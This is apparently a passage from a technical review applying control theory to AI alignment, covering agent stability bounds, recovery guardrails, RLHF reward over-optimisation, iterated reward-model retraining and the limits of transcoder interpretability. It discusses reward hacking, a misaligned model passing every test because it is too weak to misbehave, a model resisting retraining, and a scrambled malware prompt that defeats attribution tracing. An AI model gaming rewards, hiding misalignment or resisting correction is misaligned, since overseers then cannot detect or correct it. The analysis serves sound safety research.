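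Du and Chan say that even this weaker kind of bound is generally unavailable, because a language model can be confident when it is wrong. They call finding one the most important open theoretical problem in the field and report that almost none of the systems they reviewed has a stability proof. Their setting is also easier than alignment in one respect. In alignment the language model is the plant, whereas in their setting it is only part of the controller, and the plant is a machine whose equations engineers often know.

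### A stability budget for agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study an AI agent that can change a controller's parameters, switch between controllers, rearrange the software and revise its own goals. Their proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that measures how far the system is from its resting point. If the agent changes nothing, V must shrink at a rate of at least γ. Everything the agent does uses up part of that rate, and the system is stable if

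γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂

The agent changes its parameters at a speed of at most ρ and its goals at a speed of at most η, and L₁ and L₂ limit how strongly these changes affect V. The total delay is at most τ, and β here is a constant that converts the delay into lost decay. Each switch of controller multiplies V by at most ν₁, and switches are on average at least T₁ apart. The last term accounts for rearrangements of the software in the same way.

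Suppose γ is 1 per second and adaptation, goal changes and delay use up 0.5 of it. If a switch can double V and the software stays as it is, switches must be more than 0.69/0.5 = 1.4 seconds apart on average. If faster adaptation uses up another 0.2, the minimum rises to 2.3 seconds. An agent that always switches to the controller that looks best at the moment can make the system unstable by switching too often, even if every controller is stable on its own.

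The conditions of the theorem for the full budget are too strong as stated. V has to be positive whenever the agent's parameters or goals are away from their resting values, yet it also has to shrink towards zero while they stay fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the parameters and goals are already at their resting values. A smaller theorem in the same paper, on adaptation and switching, avoids this conflict because its V depends only on the state of the plant. A similar change would repair the larger theorem, but it would then no longer show that the agent's goals settle down.

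Eslami and Yu tested the smaller theorem on a simulated plant with two state variables. Without delay or adaptation, the theorem required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated loop became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. The agent was a rule that switched controllers based on the value of one variable, not a language model. They concede that the bounds may be hard to verify for language models. They also set the error from misunderstood instructions to zero, which leaves out much of what concerns an overseer. The budget limits how fast an agent may change its goals but has no term for whether the new goals are good.

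### Guardrails that recover

A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs while it runs. Most guardrails block outputs they classify as unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that blocking can be dangerous too, since a car may hit the obstacle ahead if its driving system refuses to steer. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter that reads a text description of the situation and can replace a bad action with a better one.

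The filter needs a margin that is negative when the system has failed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur if the system acts as safely as it can from then on. If a car can still pass an obstacle with 2 metres to spare, the value is 2. A few metres further on, the value may be negative even though the car has not hit anything, because a collision has become unavoidable. ReGuard allows any action that is predicted to leave the value positive, and otherwise substitutes its own action.

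Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate these values from simulated outcomes. When the model drove a simulated car, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller that knew the exact state. It also raised the success rates of other language models when it supervised them, whereas a conventional guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger did not. Adding a good recovery strategy to that guardrail hardly helped, because the guardrail detected danger too late for the strategy to work.

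In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the model that ReGuard was built on succeeded from five. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, whose failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver.

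These results support the case for recovery over refusal, but they do not guarantee robustness. In the driving test, ReGuard recognised 99% of the actions from which it could still recover, but only 56% of those from which it could not. Pandya and colleagues note that the mathematics could allow for several possible true states behind each description, but for simplicity they assume just one, much as an LQG controller treats its estimate as exact. The method also requires a simulator that gives reliable outcomes and a fixed definition of failure, which is harder to write for subtly bad advice than for collisions or overspending.

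### Steering a model while it runs

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a generative model as four nested processes: combining information across the words of a text, passing the result through the model's layers, generating an answer step by step, and interacting with the world. They propose a controller for each process, so that developers can correct a model during use without retraining it.

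When control is applied to a model's layers, for example, a linear formula estimates a feature such as negative sentiment from the model's internal activations. If the estimate is 0.9 and the limit is 0.6, the controller makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers the estimate to 0.6. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced negativity while keeping the text about as natural as before. However, the feature's true value may still exceed the limit. If the formula can be wrong by up to 0.2, the true value may be as high as 0.8, and it could be higher if the change makes the formula less accurate.

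They also describe a sampling method for finding which behaviours a user can obtain from a model. The method divides the possible outputs into cells and tries many random sequences of prompts. With ten cells, 104 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every cell that a random sequence reaches at least 5% of the time. In a test of text formality, five rounds of feedback to Gemma3-4B reached barely half of the range of formality.

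Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the rest of the range as certified unreachable, which is too strong. The samples show that random prompts rarely lead there, but a carefully constructed prompt still might. That difference matters a great deal to an overseer worried about deliberate misuse.

They acknowledge that researchers have so far designed these controllers one process at a time, and that a correction in one can disturb the others. They consider interaction the hardest process to control, because the overseer sees only the model's actions and cannot predict how the world will respond to an intervention. They think control at that level should be the last line of defence.

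### Is there a target?

The main objection to these proposals is that control theory provides methods for steering a system towards a target, but people have not agreed on a target for an AI system's values. The formal proposals all assume that the target is given.

| Proposal | Target |
|---|---|
| Perrier | A chosen score, such as a toxicity limit |
| Du and Chan | The ideal settings for a controller |
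| Eslami and Yu | The plant's resting point |
| Pandya and colleagues | No collisions; a cart under $50 |
| Amo Alonso and Pavone | A chosen range for a feature, such as sentiment |

In the example of successive generations, a wrong target has the same effect as a constant error in the measurement. The loop moves the system towards the target the developers chose, and their readings look fine. Stronger correction does not help, because even if they removed all of the measured deviation, each corrected generation would still be wrong by exactly the size of their mistake.

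Proponents reply that developers need only an acceptable region of values, not a single perfect set. This helps if the region is large compared with the possible error in the target. If someone can show that the target is wrong by at most 0.5, robust control can treat that error as part of the sensor error, but it has no method for finding the limit.

Perrier considers a related objection, Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He replies that this affects every approach based on optimisation, and that control theory has worst-case and game-theoretic methods that can allow for it. Those methods protect only against the worst error in a set that the designer has specified, which may not include every misunderstanding of human values.

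### Is there a sensor?

Critics also say that no reliable test measures how close a model is to being aligned. They add that if there were one, developers could train the model on it and would not need control theory.

The second claim is wrong, because even exact measurements can destabilise a feedback loop if they arrive late. Suppose that at each generation, developers subtract 1.2 times the measured deviation from x, and nothing else changes x. If the measurement is current, x shrinks to a fifth of its size each time and changes sign. If the measurement comes from the previous generation, x swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 10% per generation. According to control theory, a pause for testing before each new generation would help because developers could then base their correction on a current measurement.

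The claim that no reliable test exists is much harder to answer. Proponents note that developers can inspect every weight and activation and run as many tests as they like, but nobody yet knows how to turn this information into a measurement of alignment. Robust control can handle random noise and a sensor error of known maximum size, but it cannot help if an AI system is already misaligned and behaves well only because it is too weak to do otherwise. Every test would then detect no misalignment, so the developers would correct nothing.

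### What if change comes in jumps?

Control theory covers abrupt changes as well as smooth ones, which matters because a further objection to these proposals is that an AI system might change abruptly when it crosses some threshold of ability. The switching terms in Eslami and Yu's budget, for example, allow for jumps but require a limit on the size of each one and on how often they occur.

If a jump adds 100 to x in the example of successive generations, and the developers' tests and corrections work as before, that 100 shrinks to 0.24 after five generations. Even though the process is stable, the jump could put the system so far from acceptable values that it does irreversible damage before anyone corrects it. A jump in ability might also let the system resist retraining, so that the developers could no longer remove 80% of the measured deviation. If they could remove none of it, x would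 again grow by at least half with every generation.

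## Training a language model against an approximate reward

Developers routinely run one such feedback loop when they train a language model against a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have derived formulas for how the reward model's error behaves during this training, so we can check which of the four conditions for a bounded-error guarantee hold.

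### How comparisons become scores

Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the question is who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa to one that names Jacob Zuma. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores to the raters' choices with the formula

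P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%.

The comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much. If raters always prefer A to B, a wider gap between the two scores fits the data better, so the data place no limit on the gap. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that the difference between score and true value can grow without limit even if the reward model fits its training data perfectly. A good fit therefore does not guarantee the first condition, a finite bound on the error. A developer can impose a bound by capping the scores. If the score and the true value both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1.

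Developers then train the language model to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original distribution of answers.

### Why a small average error grows

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as the true value plus an error. Suppose that over the original model's answers, the two parts are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers then gives an average score of about 3.5, half from true value and half from error. The reward model has not changed, but it overrates the chosen answer by an average of 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the average error is 2.7.

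Training a language model against a reward model makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Underrated answers do not offset the overrated ones, because they score low and become rarer. Learned simulators have the same weakness. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) notes that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step, which an agent trained in it can learn to repeat.

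In the example with bell curves, the true value rises half as fast as the score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a worse result in 2022, when they trained language models against small reward models and used a larger one to stand in for the true value. As training continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It cannot happen if the error is independent of the true value and both follow bell curves, so at least one of those assumptions must fail in practice. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, training may lengthen them past the point where they are useful, and the error then rises as the true value falls.

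### The KL penalty as an error bound

Limiting the KL divergence keeps the language model close to the answers that raters judged, much as the robust controllers for learned vision kept a vehicle close to its training images. The limit also gives a bound on the error. If two distributions are a KL divergence D apart, the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most √(D/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality. If the error always lies between −M and M, its average can therefore change by at most

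2M × √(D/2) = M√(2D)

With M = 1 and D = 0.02, the average error changes by at most 0.2. With D = 2, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because an average between −1 and 1 cannot change by more than 2.

Developers usually train well beyond that point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared nine ways of training a small language model, and each worked best at a KL divergence between 27 and 45.

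If the error is unbounded but normally distributed with standard deviation s, a similar inequality limits the change in its average to s√(2D). Choosing the best of 100 answers moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 3.6, so the bound for the earlier example is 2.7, while the actual average error is 1.8. At a KL divergence of 32, the bound is eight standard deviations.

### Heavy-tailed error

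A KL limit gives no protection if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that under the original model, answers with an error of about t have probability 1/t³. Training could produce a model that gives such an answer with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average error is about 10 whatever t is, but its KL divergence from the original model shrinks as t grows. If the tail is light, so that these answers have probability e⁻ᵗ under the original model, the divergence does not shrink.

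| Error t | How often the trained model gives such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors make the score heavy-tailed while the true value is light-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the original model close to zero, yet be no better than the original. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

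They tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 answers from a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score. Outputting the best result 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but the tests measured scores rather than errors, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also expect independence to fail in practice, and they warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed. However, training might not find the extreme answers even if they existed. Capping the score prevents this failure but not ordinary over-optimisation.

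### A weaker penalty amplifies the error

The model that scores highest on the training objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common before training, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. After training with β = 1, the overrated answer is 1.6 times as common as the other. With β = 0.1 it is 148 times as common, and with β = 0.05 about 22,000 times.

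Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true value lost by training on the proxy depends on the error through this same exponential. They also prove a bound that works like a gain for the training step. When the reward changes, the average true value changes by at most the product of a constant C, the size of the reward change and the standard deviation of the true value. For scores between −1 and 1, C is at most e^(2/β)/β, which is 7.4 for β = 1 and 4.9 billion for β = 0.1. The bound for β = 0.1 is too large to be a useful guarantee, although the real sensitivity may be far lower.

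With no penalty, the gain can be infinite. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that the best policy changes continuously with the reward only under strong conditions that ensure a single best action. If two answers tie for the top score of 1.00, a model that gives each half the time is optimal. If one score rises by 0.001, only a model that always gives that answer is optimal.

These results describe a model that has reached the exact optimum. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the common training algorithms PPO, GRPO and DPO gained much less reward than the theoretical limit at the same KL divergence. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers came close to the limit. The formula for the optimum is therefore only a rough guide to how a model trained with PPO will respond to an error.

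### Designing for the worst reward

In 2026, several groups applied robust control's worst-case approach to reward models, and they had to decide what the uncertainty set should contain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include every reward that has a given correlation c with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference model. Let m be the amount by which training raises the average proxy score, in standard deviations. The worst reward in the set then improves by

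cm − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − m²)

χ² also measures distance from the reference model, but it penalises making rare behaviour common more heavily than KL divergence does. It is always at least m², and the formula guarantees an improvement only if χ² is less than m²/(1 − c²). With a correlation c of 0.9, the guarantee holds for χ² up to about 5.3 times its minimum, but with 0.4 it holds only up to about 1.19 times. In their RLHF test, the researchers used 0.4, which they chose by trying several values because they knew of no principled method.

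The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference model sometimes shows. The correlation does not constrain rewards elsewhere, so the worst case there is unlimited. The second condition, that the bound must hold wherever the loop takes the system, applies here too. Some trained models did go outside the covered region. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded those runs from the worst-case figures and reported separately how much of the behaviour was new.

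Their five test settings included traffic control, a simulated pandemic, and RLHF, in which a 70-million-parameter reward model served as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. Their method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalised distance from the reference model, and its true rewards were competitive.

A second approach lowers the score of each answer according to how uncertain the reward model is about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a range of possible scores, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They imagine an adversary who can make the score lower than the reward model predicts but pays β times the KL divergence for departing from the predicted range. If that range follows a bell curve, the worst case is

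μ − σ²/2β

With β = 0.1, an answer with a mean of 1.0 and a σ of 0.1 scores 0.95. An answer with a mean of 1.3 and a σ of 0.4 scores 0.5, so it ranks lower despite its higher mean. The deduction grows as β shrinks, which makes sense because a weaker penalty amplifies errors. Using the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty is a simplification, and Hahami and colleagues say the two values need not be equal.

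A developer can estimate μ and σ from an ensemble of separately trained reward models. If the ensemble is small, the bell-curve formula can be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. For β = 0.1, the exact worst case is 0.16, but the formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

The more serious difficulty is that σ measures disagreement, not error. Developers often build an ensemble's reward models from the same base model, so the reward models may all overrate the same answer. Their scores then agree, σ is small and the formula deducts almost nothing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models reduces the loss in proportion to 1/√n if their errors are independent and average out to zero. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them reduces the random error but leaves the bias in the reward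 used to train the language model. Hahami and colleagues say the formula helps only if the uncertainty is well calibrated, and they ran no training experiments.

### Absolute worst case or regret

Worst-case methods can be so cautious that they discard useful information. Wang and colleagues give an example and an alternative based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible choice under the same reward.

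Suppose a question has three possible answers with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the scores could be wrong by 3 in total. If the model is trained to maximise its worst-case score, an adversary lowers the score of the answer it gives most often. The best defence is to give each answer a third of the time, which ignores the scores. If the model is trained to minimise its worst-case regret, the adversary instead raises the score of an answer the model gives too rarely. Raising a low-scoring answer causes less regret because it starts from a lower score, so the best defence is to give the three answers 47%, 40% and 13% of the time.

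Wang and colleagues tested both methods on a language model with half a billion parameters. The proxy agreed with a larger reward model, which served as the true reward, on 85.7% of comparisons. They let the assumed error grow with the KL divergence. The table shows each method at the point where its true score peaked, as a gain over the original model.

| Method | Peak true score | Proxy score at that point | KL divergence |
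|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Absolute worst case | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The absolute worst-case method and the ensemble both did worse than PPO and GRPO, which do not account for error in the reward model. Pessimism therefore does not guarantee a better language model, even when the reward model is known to be imperfect.

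The regret-based result is encouraging but depends on information that an overseer would not normally have. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to estimate the initial size of the error and to tune the method's settings, and finding the peak also requires the true score. They prove that the regret-based method does at least as well as the absolute one if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, but over-optimisation is a problem because the proxy ranks some answers wrongly.

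### Retraining the reward model

As a language model's answers move away from those that raters judged, developers can collect ratings of the new ones, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters.

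More rounds helped. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, whereas after four rounds it stayed positive. But the gains levelled off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The best results came from pooling the ratings from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, the language model did not recover from over-optimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting prevents errors from carrying over in the language model's weights, so they can pass between rounds only through the reward model's data. Pooling limits the effect of errors in the newest ratings, which make up only a quarter of the data by the fourth round.

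Without such measures, errors in either model can carry over to the other. If the reward model overrates one kind of answer, the language model gives more answers of that kind. The reward model then learns mostly from those answers and has less evidence about the rest. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse cases where retraining reinforces the errors instead of correcting them, and call this alignment collapse.

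They show that a change to the language model affects its future score in two ways. It changes the answers that the current reward model scores, and it also changes the data that shape the next reward model. Standard training takes only the direct effect into account. Their correction adds an estimate of the other one. In its simplest form, it deducts from each answer's score an amount proportional to

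(score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to retraining)

An overrated answer thus loses points before the reward model is retrained. This version of the correction requires the true value, which an overseer does not have, so the paper also proposes one that compares the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 3.0 to 2.6, the answer was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its score further.

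In a small simulation with a known true value, standard training first approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The reward model kept only the latest 50 samples and received five new ones per round, so each sample was dropped after ten rounds. This is nearly the opposite of the pooling that worked for Wolf and colleagues. Further tests showed that collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true value.

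Gauthier and colleagues then trained a language model with a billion parameters for 500 rounds, with another model of the same size in place of the raters. A third model judged the results on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness. Leaving out ties, the version of the correction that uses true preferences beat standard training in 63.22% of comparisons. The version that an overseer could use in practice won 54.63%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. This is weak evidence for a practical benefit and does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

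The correction also assumes that retraining moves scores towards the truth. If raters share a mistake, such as a preference for confident answers, retraining raises the scores of those answers. The correction then adds a bonus to them as if they had been underrated, so the language model gives even more of them.

### What a small-gain condition would require

The small-gain theorem would rule out collapse if the two models responded weakly enough to each other, meaning that the product g₁g₂ was less than one. Here g₁ is the largest change in the language model's answers per unit of change in the reward model, and g₂ is the largest change in the retrained reward model per unit of change in those answers.

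Mathematicians have proved conditions of this kind for simpler systems. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they next learn from, as when a traffic forecast changes which roads people take. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining settles at a unique stable point if

ε < γ/b

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the function that training minimises, and γ is its smallest curvature. The constant b limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model and the data. When the curvature is stronger, a given shift in the data changes the retrained model less.

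*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) extends the analysis to several learners that retrain in response to one another. They settle if the spectral radius of the matrix of their sensitivities, which gives the long-run growth factor per round, is below 1. For two learners that respond only to each other, with sensitivities g₁ and g₂, the condition is g₁g₂ < 1.

Researchers can sometimes calculate the constants. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) does so for a simulated model with one parameter, where the curvature lies between 1 and 1.25. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) gives an explicit condition for a generative model that learns from its own outputs after people select the best of K samples. If each round also mixes in a fixed reference model with weight α, retraining settles when α is greater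 than (K − 1)/K. The condition requires a weight above 50% with two samples and above 87.5% with eight. It does not cover a reward model that is itself learning.

The conditions are hard to satisfy in RLHF. A neural reward model's loss has no guaranteed minimum curvature, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if any one of the assumptions fails. The language model's gain, g₁, may be very large when the KL penalty is weak. And because the reward model keeps learning, its gain over many rounds may have no limit, as with the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied.

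A loop that fails the condition does not necessarily diverge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that choosing at random among the successive retrained models leads to stability without any assumption about how the data respond, provided the loss has enough curvature. *The Reflexivity Threshold* notes that settling down does not by itself limit how badly the system performs, so meeting the condition would not be enough for safety.

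There seems to be no published measurement of g₁g₂ for a language model and its reward model. Gauthier and colleagues derive a formula for how the reward model responds to the language model, but calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, so they approximate it. They do not report a gain. The narrowing gap that Wolf and colleagues found suggests their loop was settling, but they restarted the language model in every round and stopped after four rounds.

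A developer could estimate the product by running a round of training twice, starting from slightly different reward models, and comparing the two reward models that result. If the resulting models differ by twice as much as the starting ones, the gain for that change is 2. Another change might produce a larger gain, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on the product, whereas the small-gain theorem requires an upper bound.

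## Simplified models used to explain neural networks

A reward model scores a language model's output but does not show how the model produced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation. A large network is too complex to understand directly, so they often replace parts of it with simpler components and study the replacement. An overseer who hopes to use the replacement to rule out a dangerous mechanism in the network needs to know how much the two can differ.

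### From neurons to features

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of ordinary neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead describes a vector inside the network as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Its encoder scores every feature and keeps only a few, and its decoder adds those up to rebuild the vector. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

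A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Researchers can then trace how one feature affects another. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders to study how Qwen-3 language models continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter version writes "an", and features for "accountant" are already active when it does. When the researchers set such features to zero, the probability of "an" fell. This suggests that the model had selected the noun before it wrote the article.

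### How often a full replacement agrees

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer Anthropic research model with a cross-layer transcoder and left its attention layers unchanged. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. The largest version had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for a typical token. The replacement model with this version had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts.

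The researchers chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Even so, an overseer could not treat this replacement as equivalent to the original. There seems to be no later published figure for how often a full replacement chooses the same token as the original.

Small errors in many layers are enough to produce this result. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the whole replacement would agree with the original half the time. In practice, the errors are not independent, because the later layers of a full replacement receive vectors that the earlier layers have distorted. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, so the replacement ends up running on inputs for which no one measured its error. The same happens when a car steers by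 its vision sensor and reaches positions that the training images don't cover.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a single set of features that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. On a scale where 0 means deleting a layer's MLP and 1 means keeping the original, the reconstruction scored above 0.9 in the first layer but 0.13 in the last.

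### The local replacement model

Because the full replacement is so inaccurate, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate, corrected version for each prompt they want to explain:

1. They run the original model on the prompt. They record every MLP output, where each attention layer attended, and the numbers by which the network divides its vectors to keep them at a standard size.
2. They subtract the transcoder's prediction from each MLP output. What remains is the error for that layer and token.
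3. They build a network in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs, attention and normalisation keep their recorded values, and the errors from step 2 are added as constants.

A local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. Its attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.

Suppose an MLP computes x² and its replacement computes 2x. At x = 3, the true output is 9 and the replacement gives 6, so the error is 3. The local replacement adds this error as a constant, giving 2x + 3, which is exact at x = 3. At x = 4, it gives 11 instead of 16. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to a Taylor approximation, which also matches a function at one point and departs from it further away. But a first-order Taylor approximation would also match the function's slope at x = 3, which is 6,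 while the local replacement has a slope of 2.

The exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right. A transcoder that always output zero would match as well, because the constants would supply the whole MLP output. How much of the result depends on the constants is more informative. For one prompt about telephone interviews, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms that the graph does not explain.

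Ameisen and colleagues also changed a feature in both the original model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. They differed more in later layers, especially in size. Larger transcoders reconstructed the original's activations more accurately, but the sizes of their effects matched the original's less well. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how well a replacement predicts the effect of an intervention.

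The graphs are more useful over shorter distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is good enough for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test on the original model.

### Why average error is the wrong kind of bound

Developers usually train and judge these replacements by their average error. The usual measure is root-mean-square error: square the errors, average them and take the square root. Suppose a replacement is wrong by 10 on one input in a million and exact on all others. Its root-mean-square error is

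√(10² / 1,000,000) = 0.01

A small-gain argument needs a limit on the largest error, and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 does not provide one. It is compatible with an error of 100 on one input in a hundred million. A system that handles 100 million requests a day would receive such an input about once a day.

The average error also changes when the inputs do. If users learn to trigger the bad case, or training makes it more common, so that it accounts for one input in ten, the root-mean-square error rises to about 3.2, even though the replacement is unchanged. If the model writes the input texts itself, this shift requires a KL divergence of only about 1.1, far less than training against a reward model usually produces.

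For inputs from a fixed distribution, average error does support a guarantee. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, consider a network in which a reconstruction replaces the vector at one layer. They prove that

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is a Lipschitz constant for the part of the network after that layer, and both errors are root-mean-square averages over the same distribution of inputs. If L = 5 and the reconstruction error is 0.01, the output error is at most 0.05. This bound is useful for questions about typical behaviour, such as whether a set of features accounts for most of an image classifier's decisions. It is most practical when only a simple final layer follows the reconstruction, because L is then easy to calculate.

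The inequality also holds for each input separately, so a limit on the largest reconstruction error would give a limit on the largest output error. With L = 5, a reconstruction error of 10 could change the output by up to 50. But random testing cannot establish the largest error. A million random inputs would have a 37% chance of missing a case that occurs once in a million, and an attacker would not choose inputs at random.

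Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt, written in scrambled letters, that asks for malware. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, refuses. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words are error terms, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder fails here because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. An overseer worried about misuse cares especially about such prompts.

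### Explanations on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a simplified model can match a neural network on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to match brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine where the models attend. With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, a simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. Its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. A model simplified in another way did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. An overseer therefore could not assume that a simplified model errs on the safe side.

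Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had more success in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) by looking at the original networks instead of replacements. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training data fitted both the rule that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the stricter rule that the brackets must also be properly nested. All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. A model's answer for a string such as "())(" shows which rule it has learned, because the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

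The researchers looked for attention heads, separate units within an attention layer, that distinguish the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But the heads did not necessarily cause this behaviour. Disabling them showed that some kinds of head had made the models less likely to apply the rule.

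This result is encouraging because it shows that researchers can use a network's internals to predict how it will behave in new conditions. But Li and colleagues needed many models to find the pattern, and they had to be able to check how those models behaved on unfamiliar strings. An overseer of a single large model doesn't have a set of models to compare, and she can't test the behaviour she fears most in every situation where it might occur.

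The experiment also produced a few models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, even a perfect account of how these models processed familiar strings could have missed the mechanism that controlled their behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

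### Attribution graphs under intervention

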